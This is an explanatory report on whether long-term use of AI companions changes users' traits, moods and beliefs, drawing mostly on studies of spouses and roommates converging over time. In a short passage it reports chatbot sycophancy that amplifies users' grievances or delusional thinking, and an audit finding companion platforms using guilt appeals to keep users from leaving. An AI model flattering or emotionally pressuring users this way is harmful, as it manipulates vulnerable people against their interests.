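# Can long-term interaction with AI companions change users' personality, emotions and beliefs?

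## What it would mean for a companion to change a person

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses over time as a friend, confidant or partner. Some, such as Replika and Character.AI, are made for this, and the user talks to a character with its own name and manner. Others are general assistants like ChatGPT that a user has come to treat as a companion. People who live or work together influence one another's moods and opinions, and months of daily talk with a chatbot might influence a user in a similar way.

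Whether an AI companion changes a person depends on what counts as change. A user might feel calmer after an evening's chat, start describing themselves as outgoing, become more outgoing in a way that old friends notice, or form a new opinion about vaccines. Evidence for one of these changes is often poor evidence for another.

Researchers disagree about which chatbots count as companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reserves the term for systems "built for ongoing, emotionally meaningful relationships", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also defines companions by their design. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who talk to text-based AI for social purposes. In that survey, 74.9% named a general-purpose chatbot as their companion, and only 19.7% named a dedicated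 companion app. Defining companions by design would exclude most of these users, so it is better to define them by use.

### How many people use them

The widest recent survey, by the polling firm Gallup, questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of these young people are not using a chatbot to make up for a lack of friends.

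Estimates of how many adults use AI companions vary a good deal with the wording of the question. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, count 27% of online American adults as companion users, but their definition includes anyone who uses chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes. Only 20% of that group had turned to AI out of loneliness, and 9% for romantic chat. Elon University's summary of the same survey (2026) adds that 31% of the group, or roughly 8% of online adults, call their chatbot a friend. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites a national survey with a narrower question, in which 16% of American adults had used AI for social companionship.

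Far fewer people use an AI companion daily than have tried one. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 20.2% had used an AI companion at least once. Of those, 31.1% had used one only once or twice, 20.8% used one several times a week and 7.6% used one daily, so about 1.5% of the whole sample were daily users. The national share is probably lower, because the respondents came from an online research panel where 92.7% had used a chatbot of some kind, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC.

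This question mainly concerns regular users. Participants in Sahandi and Banks's sample spent an average of 5.5 hours a week with their companions, and the companions they described had existed for an average of 19 months. Both figures varied widely, with standard deviations of 7.5 hours and 31 months. When a quantity can't go below zero, a standard deviation larger than the mean usually indicates that a few very heavy users raise the average and the typical user is well below it.

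### What makes a companion persistent

Without memory, every conversation would start from scratch, so companion software saves old conversations, or summaries of them, and feeds the relevant parts back to the model before it replies. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a comparison of companion and assistant systems, found that assistants mostly store what they need to keep helping the user, while companions more explicitly store a history of the relationship. One companion system, Miru, keeps notes on the user's emotional triggers, habits and growing familiarity.

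One woman interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) liked it when her companion asked whether her last batch of jasmine had dried yet. She was less pleased when it asked "are you okay?" during a happy karaoke session, two days after a low mood. Eight interviews can't show how common either experience is, but the karaoke case suggests how a companion's memory might affect how a user feels, since it can bring a bad week back into conversation.

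A persistent companion also needs a stable persona, with the same character and much the same manner and opinions from month to month. *Mikasa* (2026), a design paper about a character-driven companion, argues from design experience, without measurements of drift, that many systems adapt their tone and stance to whatever the user types, so their personality drifts. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) calls lasting AI identity a difficult scientific and engineering problem. If the persona drifts toward the user, the two will grow more alike even if the user doesn't change.

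De Freitas argues that companions have one advantage over human partners, because they are always available and reliably validate the user's feelings without seeming to judge. In an interview study De Freitas describes, 14 Replika users talked to the app daily, for minutes to hours. Some kept it open while they worked, and others routinely used it at lunch or bedtime. Few friends could provide that much contact, so if influence grows with hours of exposure, a companion has an unusual opportunity to influence its user.

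### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A *trait* is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way. Psychologists usually measure traits on the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. In a typical questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory, people rate short statements about themselves from 1 to 5, such as that they are talkative or worry a lot. Traits normally change over years. The best-known exception is psychotherapy, which can measurably lower neuroticism within a few months.

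*Self-concept* is how a person describes their own traits. The standard trait questionnaire is also a self-description, so a higher extraversion score could mean that someone has started going to parties or only that they have started to think of themselves as a party-goer. Self-concept can shift within an hour, and experiments have found that a single conversation with a chatbot can shift it. To tell a change in personality from a change in self-concept, researchers need ratings from friends, records of behaviour, or a repeat test long after the conversation. Sahandi and Banks used a related measure from companion research, in which users pick one of seven pairs of overlapping circles to show how far the AI and the self overlap. It captures felt closeness but doesn't show that the user has taken on any of the companion's characteristics.

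*Affect* means moods and emotions as people feel them, over minutes to days. Participants rate words like "cheerful" or "upset", either a single time or several times a day when a phone prompts them. Affect can change quickly, but the change may not last. In an experiment that De Freitas describes, talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness on each day of a week, but the benefit did not build up from session to session. Loneliness can be a passing feeling or a lasting condition, and a study's result may depend on which one it measured.

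A *belief* is something a person holds to be true. Research on belief change usually also covers attitudes, meaning what a person is for or against. Researchers usually measure both by asking people how much they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. An opinion about an unfamiliar tax can change in ten minutes, while religious and party loyalties often last for decades.

### Four routes to change

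*Convergence* means that the user becomes more like the companion. For example, a gloomy man whose companion is always upbeat might notice after six months that he has started looking for the bright side, in phrases much like the companion's.

*Amplification* strengthens something the user already feels or believes. Suppose a woman complains to her companion about a colleague, the chatbot agrees that the colleague is being unfair, and she comes back the next evening angrier. The chatbot has no view of its own about the colleague, only a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the concern that general-purpose chatbots might amplify delusional thinking in people who are already vulnerable.

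*Displacement* changes a person through what they stop doing. Someone who used to ring their sister after work now talks to the companion instead and calls her less. The content of the chats may hardly matter. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the fourteen-day group grew less lonely and saw more people in person, although 84.4% of participants said productivity was their most frequent use of AI. Some reported asking people for help they would otherwise have got from the chatbot.

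In *deliberate coaching or persuasion*, somebody chooses the goal. It may be the user, as when a shy student rehearses small talk with a companion before a party to become less shy. The company can also choose the goal. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional pressure, such as guilt appeals, when users tried to end a conversation.

These routes are worth separating because they predict different things. If a gloomy user talks to an upbeat companion, convergence predicts a more cheerful user, whereas amplification predicts a gloomier one if the chatbot keeps agreeing that things are bad. Displacement predicts much the same result whatever the companion's personality, and coaching predicts that the user will move toward the goal even when the companion is nothing like it. In real use the routes overlap. A warm, agreeable chatbot could make someone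 warmer by example or more self-righteous by constant agreement, and it will be hard to tell which route caused the change from a study that tests only one persona.

### Why similarity alone proves nothing

If a survey found that long-term users resemble their companions, it wouldn't show that the companions had changed them, because the users might have chosen companions that were already like them. This is called *selection*, and it also happens when people choose partners, friends and jobs. Married couples resemble each other, for example, but studies that follow them for years find that much of the resemblance was there at the start and that their traits barely converge.

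The usual measure of how alike partners are is the *similarity correlation*, the correlation between one partner's scores and the other's across many pairs. A value of 0 means that one partner's score doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 means that it predicts it exactly. The correlation rises over time if partners converge, but it can also rise when nobody changes.

In a hypothetical group of 100 couples, half the people are outgoing and half are reserved. If they paired at random, about 50 couples would match, and the correlation between partners would be 0. But people slightly prefer partners like themselves, so 60 couples match. Over ten years, half of the mismatched couples separate, compared with one in six of the matched couples.

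| | Matched couples | Unlike couples | Similarity correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairing | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Ten years later | 50 | 20 | 0.43 |

With equal numbers of outgoing and reserved people, the correlation is the share of matched couples minus the share of unlike ones. That is 60% minus 40%, or 0.20, at the start, and 50/70 minus 20/70, or about 0.43, after the break-ups. Selection raised the correlation from 0 to 0.20, and the break-ups then more than doubled it, although everyone stayed as outgoing or reserved as before.

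Both errors are likely in studies of companion use, because users pick or design a character that suits them, and those who dislike their companion can easily delete the app. A survey of people who have kept a companion for two years leaves out everyone who quit earlier.

People who use AI companions may have differed from other people before they started. Gallup found more loneliness among young people who use AI as a friend, but its researchers said they could not tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in which existing vulnerabilities drive heavier use. If that is right, heavy users would look worse off than light users even if the chatbots had no effect on them.

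To find out whether a companion changes people, researchers need to measure them before they start using it and keep measuring the same people afterward, including those who quit. It also helps to examine the user and the companion separately, because a rising correlation between them can't show which one changed.

### Putting a size on change

The *standardised effect*, written *d*, is a change, or a difference between groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. If extraversion scores on a 1-to-5 scale have a standard deviation of 0.7, and companion users gain 0.14 points more than a comparison group, *d* is 0.14/0.7, or 0.2. With bell-shaped scores, a shift of that size moves an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, a change that a friend might not notice.

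*Pull* is the share of the gap between user and companion that closes in a given time:

pull = (user's later score − user's first score) / (companion's score − user's first score)

Suppose a user scores 2.5 on extraversion and their companion scores 4.5. If the user scores 2.6 a year later, the 2.0-point gap has shrunk by 0.1 points, or 5%, and the user's change is a *d* of about 0.14. If the companion had scored 3.0 instead, the same 5% rate would have moved the user by only 0.025 points, a *d* of about 0.04, which almost any study would miss. A trial that pairs people with companions much like themselves could therefore find no effect even if convergence is real.

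When every user talks to the same persona, pull and *d* can still be calculated, but the similarity correlation cannot. A correlation needs both the users' scores and the companions' scores to vary, and here the companion's score is the same for everyone.

A companion can appear to pull users toward its own scores even when it has no effect. People who score unusually low on one test tend to score nearer the average on the next, because part of the low score was due to chance. If the companion sits near the average, this looks like the user becoming more like the companion. A comparison group without the companion, tested on the same dates, shows how much of the change would have happened anyway.

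Scoring the companion is also difficult, and relying on the user's ratings is risky. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 companion users talk to an unfamiliar generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, participants' impressions of the new chatbot began to converge on their impressions of their own companions. This was a change in how participants saw the chatbot, not evidence of a change in their own traits. It does suggest that a user's rating of a companion partly reflects the user, so it is safer to have independent raters score the companion from transcripts.

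## Married couples' traits and attitudes

Marriage is a natural first comparison because few people spend as much time with anyone else as with their spouse. If years of daily contact reliably made one person's traits more like another's, spouses should become more similar the longer they are married.

### Traits in long marriages

The quickest way to test whether spouses grow more alike is to compare couples who have been married for different lengths of time, since spouses in longer marriages should then be more similar. *Is Spousal Similarity for Personality a Matter of Convergence or Selection?* (Humbad, Donnellan and colleagues, 2010) used personality questionnaires from 1,296 married couples in Minnesota and found that, for most traits, the correlation between spouses was no higher in longer marriages. *Time* reported that couples who had been together for decades seemed no more similar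 than couples married for a couple of years.

The spouses weren't very similar in the first place. The median correlation between spouses across traits was 0.11, and only traditionalism, at 0.49, was above 0.2. Traditionalism is closer to a set of values than a temperament. Matthew McGue, a co-author of the study, told the news site MinnPost that extraverts often marry introverts but conservatives seldom marry liberals.

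Aggression was the only trait on which spouses showed some sign of growing more alike. McGue suggested that people may copy the aggression of whoever they live with, though retaliation would produce the same pattern. The trend could also be due to chance, since a study that tests many traits will sometimes find a trend in one of them that isn't real.

Comparing marriages of different lengths can wrongly suggest that spouses grow more alike, because couples who married in 1965 may have chosen each other differently from couples who married in 2000. For example, *Only the Congruent Survive* (Rammstedt and Schupp, 2008) compared 6,909 couples from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly survey of households, and found that spouses in longer marriages were more similar in agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. For openness, the correlation between spouses was 0.26 among couples married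 for less than five years and 0.47 among those married for more than forty.

It looked different when researchers went back to the same couples. Rammstedt, Spinath and colleagues (2013), in *Personality Changes in Couples*, compared spouses' scores in 2005 and 2009, separating the 4,610 couples who stayed together from the 199 who had split up by 2010. The similarity correlations were:

| | Stayed together, 2005 | Stayed together, 2009 | Separated, 2005 | Separated, 2009 |
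|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Neuroticism | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Openness | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.11 | −0.13 |

Among the couples who stayed together, no correlation between partners changed by more than 0.01. Among those who separated, the average correlation fell from 0.18 to 0.03. Perhaps living together had kept these partners alike, an influence that would not appear as a rising correlation. But with only 199 couples, chance can shift a single correlation by more than 0.1, and only the fall in openness was statistically significant.

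Four years might be too short to detect a slow change. The rise in openness similarity that Rammstedt and Schupp found is roughly 0.005 per year of marriage, or 0.02 over four years, which a follow-up of this size could easily miss. If couples converged at that rate, their similarity should rise by about 0.06 over twelve years. Replication Index's *Open SOEP spousal similarity in personality* (2020), a blog analysis of the same German survey, covers 1,860 couples who answered the personality questions in 2005, 2009, 2013 and 2017. Their similarity in openness fell from 0.23 to 0.20, and the average across all five traits from 0.18 to 0.16. So the high similarity of couples in very long marriages probably reflects how older generations chose partners, or which of their marriages lasted.

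In *Personality trait similarity in recently cohabiting couples*, van Scheppingen, Olaru and Leopold (2024) followed 1,180 German couples for up to 16 years, starting in their first years of living together. Partners were already alike in every Big Five trait except neuroticism, and they didn't become more alike over time. Couples who differed more were generally no more likely to break up.

The same study found that partners' conscientiousness tended to change in the same direction, which is easy to mistake for convergence. If having a baby makes both parents better organised by the same amount, their scores rise together but the gap between them stays the same. A shared event can cause such parallel changes without either partner influencing the other.

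Some researchers do see a role for convergence. Sjaarda and Kutalik (2023), in *Partner choice, confounding and trait convergence all contribute to phenotypic partner similarity*, examined 118 traits in 51,664 British couples. They used genetic variants, which marriage can't change, to help separate the causes of similarity. They found evidence of partner choice for 64 traits, and for 40 of those, outside factors such as household income seemed to add to the resemblance. The traits include both physical characteristics and behaviour, so the convergence they report is weak evidence about personality.

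### Newlyweds change, but not toward each other

Spouses' personalities can change even when their similarity to each other stays stable. Lavner, Weiss and colleagues (2018, *Personality Change Among Newlyweds*) gave 169 couples a 50-item Big Five questionnaire three times during their first 18 months of marriage. Both husbands and wives became less agreeable. Husbands also became less extraverted and more conscientious, while wives became less neurotic and less open.

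Some of these changes were sizeable. Among wives who hadn't lived with their husbands before the wedding, neuroticism fell by 1.28 points every six months, a *d* of about 0.35 over a year (based on the wives' initial standard deviation of 7.4). Wives who had already lived with their husbands had no such fall. The study had no unmarried comparison group, so it can't show that marriage caused these changes.

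The average husband and the average wife became more alike on two traits. Husbands started out less conscientious than wives and became more conscientious, while wives started out more neurotic than husbands and became less neurotic. But this doesn't show that individual husbands became more like their own wives. If every husband's conscientiousness rose by one point, those who were already more conscientious than their wives would become less like them, and the correlation between spouses' scores wouldn't change.

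The best contrary evidence on traits also comes from newlyweds. *Similarity, convergence, and relationship satisfaction in dating and married couples* (Gonzaga et al., 2007) followed newlywed couples for a year and measured their personality and emotions around laboratory conversations. Couples whose personalities converged were more satisfied with the relationship, and converging emotions statistically accounted for the link. Perhaps becoming more alike helps partners react to things in the same way, which makes the marriage happier.

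That result, however, concerns differences between couples. If half of the couples grow closer in personality and half drift apart, the average change can be zero, but the ones who grew closer may still be happier. Happiness could also cause the convergence, if happy couples are more willing to adapt to each other. Gonzaga and two other colleagues later studied couples from an online relationship service who had taken a personality test before they met and two more after marrying. As Rammstedt and colleagues note, that study found no increase in resemblance. Couples who converged more still tended to be more satisfied later, so some couples may grow more alike even though the average couple does not.

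### Attitudes and wellbeing

Partners resemble each other much more in politics than in personality. This too could be because people choose partners who are already like them. *Romantic Partners Are Similar in Their Well-Being and Sociopolitical Attitudes* (Hammond and Sibley, 2021) tested this by following 171 New Zealand couples on 35 measures, including traits, wellbeing, and political and religious attitudes. Participants filled in the questionnaires once a year from 2015 to 2018 (Manis, 2022, *Couples’ well-being and sociopolitical attitudes change independently over time*).

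Hammond and Sibley estimated a starting level and a direction of change for each person on each measure. If partners converge over the long term, their directions of change should be correlated, so knowing that a wife had become more liberal over the four years would help to predict whether her husband had. This kind of model can also detect short-term convergence, in which both partners score above their own trends in the same year. The researchers found a few cases of short-term convergence in social and political views, but in general people changed independently of their partners.

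The long-term test can make convergence look like divergence, because partners who meet in the middle change in opposite directions. Manis reports that partners diverged in their satisfaction with the economy, because one became more satisfied as the other became less so. But whether their views moved apart or together depends on which partner was more satisfied at the start. The sample is also small for this test. With 171 couples, a correlation between partners' changes has to reach about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance, even if each person's change is measured perfectly.

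A much larger study from the same New Zealand panel, *Intimate Partners’ Political Influence* (Fluit, Overall and colleagues, 2025), did find political influence. It used ten yearly surveys of 1,613 couples, who rated their support for six parties from 1 to 7. For all six parties, when one partner's support rose above its usual level, the other's tended to do the same a year later. When a man's support for the centre-right National Party was one point above his usual level, his partner's was about 0.13 points above hers the next year. The figure from women to men was 0.08.

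For five of the parties, the effects ranged from 0.06 to 0.13 points. For ACT, a libertarian party, they were 0.18 from women to men and 0.27 from men to women. These are temporary shifts around each person's usual level, so they don't necessarily bring partners' long-run views closer together. Partners who watch the same news might also react to it at different speeds, which could look like influence. Fluit and colleagues found no effect when they ran the same test on how liberal or conservative people called themselves, so a spouse may be able to change someone's opinion of a party without changing whether they consider themselves liberal or conservative.

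Most couples already agree on politics, which leaves little room to converge. *A House Divided* (Yang, Olaru and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,980 politically mixed couples in the Netherlands, Switzerland and Germany over 14 to 24 years. Both partners generally moved toward each other's political views, and people converged faster when their partner's initial views were less extreme.

This is the strongest evidence here of lasting convergence in attitudes, but some of the convergence may be unusual scores returning toward the average, because the researchers chose couples who disagreed. Researchers could check this by pairing each person with a stranger who differed from them by the same amount and measuring how much of that gap closes anyway.

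Other attitudes have shown no convergence so far. Miculka and Imhoff (2026), in *Dyadic Dynamic in Generalized Political Attitudes*, measured authoritarianism, support for hierarchy between groups, and a general readiness to believe in conspiracies. Partners' scores correlated at 0.33 to 0.57 but didn't converge in either of two samples. The follow-ups lasted only two and six months, and just 76 of 249 couples completed the shorter one, so slow convergence remains possible.

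The evidence on wellbeing is less clear. *Don't Drag Me Down* (Stavrova and Chopik, 2023) tracked 21,894 German and Dutch couples for up to 37 years and found that partners' wellbeing became more similar. This was almost entirely because the happier partner became less happy, while the other stayed the same or improved slightly. If partners were influencing each other, this is a reason to doubt that a cheerful AI companion would make an unhappy user much happier. But the same pattern would appear without any influence if each partner's wellbeing returned toward the average and wellbeing in general declined slightly over the years. *Mechanisms creating homogamy in depressiveness in couples*, a Czech study of the lasting tendency to feel low, found no convergence overall and slow convergence in two subgroups.

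### Could these studies have missed convergence?

Partners may converge early, before researchers start studying them. The lasting couples in Rammstedt and colleagues' sample had been married for 24 years on average, and even Lavner and colleagues' newlyweds had known each other for more than four years. Hammond told the NZ Herald that people might change a lot in their first year of dating, as they share new experiences and argue over their values. A study of couples moving in together found that partners' views of the move didn't converge over half a year. The psychologist who led it said in PsyPost's *What psychologists noticed about couples who are happiest when moving in together* that the views could have converged in the days before the first questionnaire.

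For personality, the best evidence on this question comes from Gonzaga's couples from the relationship service, who were first tested before they met. None of the studies here tested couples' attitudes that early. This gap matters for AI companions because new users are in the first months of a relationship, not decades into one. Emotions may well change faster than traits, and some studies of dating partners have found that their emotions became more similar within months.

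Imprecise questionnaires are a smaller concern. The German survey used only three questions per trait, and answers to the three agreed moderately, with reliabilities between 0.50 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect. Imprecise scores make couples look less similar than they are and make a small rise in similarity harder to detect. But Humbad and colleagues used 198 questions, according to Live Science's *Opposites Don't Attract*, and found much the same thing.

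Another problem is that spouses may share a way of filling in questionnaires. Some people rate themselves well on everything, describing themselves as kind, hardworking, curious and calm. Psychologists call this tendency *halo bias*. Replication Index used a statistical model to separate halo bias from the traits themselves. The lasting part of halo bias correlated at 0.71 between spouses. With the bias removed, the correlations for lasting traits ranged from −0.10 for extraversion to 0.14 for conscientiousness. Much of the apparent similarity in couples' personalities may therefore be similarity in halo bias.

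In the same model, spouses' halo bias at the time of each survey became less alike, with the correlation falling from 0.62 in 2005 to 0.28 in 2017. This decline could have hidden a growing similarity in their actual traits, but it doesn't seem to have. After correction for the bias, similarity rose slightly for extraversion, openness and agreeableness, fell for neuroticism and conscientiousness, and was flat on average. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the model uses only fifteen questions.

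Ratings by other people would help, though a spouse's rating may have some of the same bias. Lenhausen, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, notes that relatively few studies have tracked adult personality through reports from friends or family. Daily praise from a chatbot could create a similar bias in companion research by raising a user's self-ratings on every good quality at once.

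### The largest change the data allow

Some convergence could still have gone undetected in the German data. With 4,610 couples, chance could shift the difference between the 2005 and 2009 correlations by about 0.04 in either direction. The average measured change was zero, so the true correlation between spouses could have risen by up to 0.04 in four years, or 0.01 a year.

To turn this into pull, suppose that both spouses close the same share *p* of the gap between them every year and that nothing else changes. The similarity correlation *r* then rises each year by about

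2*p*(1 − *r*²)

With a correlation of 0.21 between spouses (*r*), each spouse would have to close about 0.5% of the gap between them in a year (*p* ≈ 0.005) for the correlation to rise by 0.01. Correcting for the short questionnaire raises that share to just under 1%. At that rate, someone two standard deviations less extraverted than their spouse would become more extraverted by less than 0.02 standard deviations (*d*) a year.

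Spouses could be influencing each other more than it appears. People also change for their own reasons, which makes spouses less alike, and their influence on each other might offset this. In the Replication Index analysis, spouses' 2005 scores correlated at 0.18 on average, but one spouse's 2005 score correlated at only 0.12 with the other's 2009 score. If four years of change in one spouse removes a third of the correlation, independent change in both should remove more than half, but their 2009 scores again correlated at 0.18.

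If mutual influence did all of that restoring, each spouse would have to move roughly 2% or 3% of the way toward the other each year. This is a generous upper limit, because shared halo bias probably explains much of the pattern. It also applies to established couples rather than new ones. Even at 3%, a person two standard deviations from their spouse would move by only *d* = 0.06 in a year.

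## Dating partners' and roommates' emotions

Studies of dating couples and new college roommates cover the earlier stages of a relationship, which most studies of spouses miss. Roommates are especially useful because universities often pair strangers, so similarities between roommates are less likely than those between partners to result from people choosing someone like themselves.

### Emotional reactions over six to nine months

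*Emotional Convergence Between People Over Time* (Anderson, Keltner and John, 2003) provides the best-known evidence that emotions converge. In three studies, the researchers provoked emotions in the laboratory, measured how strongly each person responded, and correlated partners' responses to measure their similarity.

Two of the studies tested the same pairs twice. The other tested roommates once, in separate rooms, after seven months of living together. The intervals in the last column, calculated from the number of pairs, show how far chance could have shifted each later figure.

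| | Pairs | First similarity | Later similarity | 95% interval for later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating couples, 6 months apart | 38 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.29 to 0.75 |
| Roommates, 9 months apart | 25 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.20 to 0.78 |
| Roommates in separate rooms, 7 months | 35 | not measured | 0.29 | −0.05 to 0.57 |

The roommates in the second row started out no more alike than strangers, but after nine months they were about as similar as the dating couples. The third study put the two people in each pair in separate rooms, so they could not catch each other's mood during the test. Any similarity in their reactions must therefore come from something that existed before the test.

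Pairs did not become more similar in their Big Five traits in either of the studies that tested them twice. If the results are right, two people's emotional reactions can become more alike without their personalities doing so. Among the newlyweds in *Similarity, convergence, and relationship satisfaction in dating and married couples*, however, emotional and personality convergence tended to occur together.

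If both people close the same share of the gap between them and nothing else changes, as assumed for the spouses, each roommate would have to move about 22% of the way toward the other in nine months to get from 0.02 to 0.55. Each dating partner would have to move about 14% of the way in six months. Emotional reactions would then be converging roughly ten times as fast as spouses' traits, even using the generous upper limit of 3% a year for traits.

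### How much of the rise could be chance

That speed is very uncertain because there were so few pairs. If the true later similarity among roommates was 0.20, the bottom of its interval, each roommate moved only about 8% of the way. If it was 0.78, each moved about 32% of the way. The starting similarity of 0.02 is just as imprecise, so the real uncertainty is even wider.

Anderson and colleagues also report some one-tailed p-values. A one-tailed test checks only whether similarity is higher than expected, not whether it is lower, which halves the p-value when the result is in the predicted direction. For the roommates in separate rooms, a correlation of 0.29 across 35 pairs has a one-tailed p of about 0.05 and a two-tailed p of about 0.09, so whether it counts as significant depends on the test.

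The evidence for the rises themselves is no stronger. A simple two-tailed test that treats the two sessions as independent gives a p of about 0.05 for the roommates and 0.18 for the dating couples. Testing the same people twice usually makes a comparison somewhat more sensitive than this, but how much more depends on how stable their reactions are. Pooling the two studies gives a p of about 0.02, so some convergence probably occurred in these samples, though it could have been slight.

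Break-ups might also have inflated the rise in the dating couples' correlation. Anderson and colleagues found that emotionally similar couples were less likely to split up. The same 38 couples supplied both correlations, so the rise can't come simply from losing dissimilar couples between sessions. But couples whose emotions were becoming less similar may have been more likely to separate and miss the second session, which would leave too many converging couples in the sample. This is less of a problem for roommates, who usually have to live together until the end of the year.

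### Low mood in larger samples

Larger studies have looked for convergence in negative moods and symptoms of depression, and most have found little. *Concordance on negative emotion in close relationships* (2004) surveyed 153 dating couples about both at three points six weeks apart, and ran a similar study of 170 pairs of roommates. Couples' and roommates' scores were usually correlated at every point. But after controlling for each person's earlier mood and the pair's initial similarity, the analysis found no evidence that dating partners passed on their moods, and only minimal evidence that roommates did. Pairs who had been together longer were no more alike.

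This is a stricter test than looking for a rise in correlation, because it measures whether one person's mood predicts a later change in the other's. The couples' study could still have missed an effect, since it lasted only twelve weeks and 153 couples are too few to rule out a weak one. Controlling for initial similarity also excludes any convergence before the first survey.

Quinn, Canevello and Crocker (2023), in *Understanding the role of depressive symptoms in academic outcomes*, studied relationships closer to their start. They recruited 245 pairs of first-year roommates at three American universities who had not known each other before living together and had shared a room for three weeks on average. The correlation between roommates' depressive symptoms was 0.02 at first and 0.12 at the end of the autumn term.

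With 245 pairs, the 95% interval around 0.12 is about 0 to 0.24, which barely overlaps with Anderson and colleagues' interval for roommates. On the same assumptions as before, each student moved about 5% of the way toward the other in a term, though even that could be due to chance. However, the researchers found that symptoms spread between roommates who felt close to each other, at the end of both the autumn and spring terms. They measured closeness rather than assigning it, so close pairs may also have spent more time in the same places and had more friends and troubles in common.

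Earlier roommate studies disagree. Quinn and colleagues describe one in which a student's depressive symptoms predicted the roommate's symptoms three weeks later. They also describe a large study over a full academic year that found a small effect for anxiety and none for depression or happiness.

These results don't directly contradict Anderson and colleagues, who measured reactions to events in a laboratory. Two roommates might come to laugh at the same jokes even if one of them has a miserable term because of a sick parent. But the studies of mood over weeks are more relevant to whether an AI companion would leave someone more or less depressed, and they suggest a small effect at most.

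### From one hour to the next

If partners' moods converge over months, we might expect one partner's mood to affect the other's within hours. Sels, Ceulemans and colleagues (2016), in *Emotional Interdependence and Well-Being in Close Relationships*, looked for this in 50 couples, mostly in Belgium. Ten times a day for a week, phones prompted both partners at the same moment to rate eight emotions, such as anger and cheerfulness, from 0 to 100. For each couple separately, the researchers tested whether one partner's emotions predicted the other's at the next prompt, on average about 72 minutes later.

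They found such an effect in only 18 of the 50 couples. It ran only from the man to the woman in nine of these, only from the woman to the man in seven, and both ways in two. Restricting the analysis to times when partners had been in contact made no difference, and couples who lived together were no more strongly linked than couples who lived apart.

Even 18 linked couples may be an overcount, because the researchers counted a couple as linked if any one of eight possible effects was significant at the 5% level. If no partner ever influenced the other and the eight tests were independent, about a third of couples, or 17 out of 50, would still pass by chance. Chance would also produce about two couples with effects in both directions.

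As a check, Sels and colleagues scrambled the order of the men's reports, and the links in the 18 couples became weaker. But they had picked those couples because their links looked strong, so one would expect weaker links in any second calculation. On the other hand, each couple provided only about 48 usable moments, enough to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one. Weak influence could therefore be present in most couples without being detected in any of them.

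Sels and other colleagues then tested whether such links could arise by chance, comparing real couples with "pseudo-couples" made by pairing people at random (*The occurrence and correlates of emotional interdependence in romantic relationships*, 2020). On average, real couples' emotions were more strongly linked than those of pseudo-couples, but only a minority of individual couples stood out from the random pairs. The strength of the link also varied between settings and timescales and had no clear connection with how close the partners were.

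*Despite popular belief, study finds little evidence of emotional interdependence* (Dolan, 2019) describes the three studies. In one, 79 couples discussed health topics, then watched a video of the conversation and turned a dial to show how they had felt each second. In fewer than half of the couples, the partners' emotions moved together substantially more than those of pseudo-couples. Another study sent 50 couples ten phone prompts a day, and the last used both methods with another 101 couples.

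The amount of time that partners spent together seemed to make little difference. That weakens the argument that an AI companion's constant availability would give it unusual influence, at least over moods from hour to hour. People can also feel more in tune with someone than they are. Sels told Dolan about related work in which partners' perceived similarity predicted how much love they felt, and overestimating it seemed to help. A user may sincerely report that their companion shares their moods, and feel closer to it as a result, without their moods having changed.

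### Which partner changes

Anderson and colleagues found that as two partners became more alike emotionally, the one with less power did most of the changing. The more powerful partner's emotional responses at the first session correlated at 0.69 with the less powerful partner's responses at the second. In the other direction, the correlation was only 0.19. If these correlations are treated as independent, chance would seldom produce so large a difference even with only 25 pairs (p of about 0.03), but the exact figures are not reliable.

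It is hard to say whether a user or their AI companion has more power. The user can rewrite the companion's character or delete it, and the software usually adapts to the user's tone. This suggests that the companion is the weaker partner and would be expected to do most of the changing. But a user who depends on the companion for comfort and fears losing it may have less power than their control over the software implies. The results from couples don't show which of these matters more.

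Partners may also change unequally for reasons other than power. In Stavrova and Chopik's study of German and Dutch couples, most of the change was in the happier partner's wellbeing. Among the German couples, the happier partner's life satisfaction began at an average of 8.25 on a scale from 0 to 10 and fell by about 0.06 points a year. The less happy partner's began at 6.42 and stayed flat.

Over the full 37 years of the survey, that adds up to a fall of 2.22 points, which would leave the partner who was happier at first less happy than the other. Influence between partners can't explain this reversal on its own, because it should weaken as the gap between them closes. The 37-year figure is also largely an extrapolation, since the average couple took part in fewer than eight yearly surveys.

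The Dutch couples rated their emotions as well as their satisfaction on a 7-point scale. The model predicts that over 14 years, the partner who starts with more positive emotions loses 0.41 points while the other gains 0.14. Each year, the happier partner drops by about 4% of the initial gap between them, and the less happy one rises by just over 1%. Negative emotions showed the same imbalance, rising by 0.38 points in the partner who started with fewer and falling by only 0.17 in the other.

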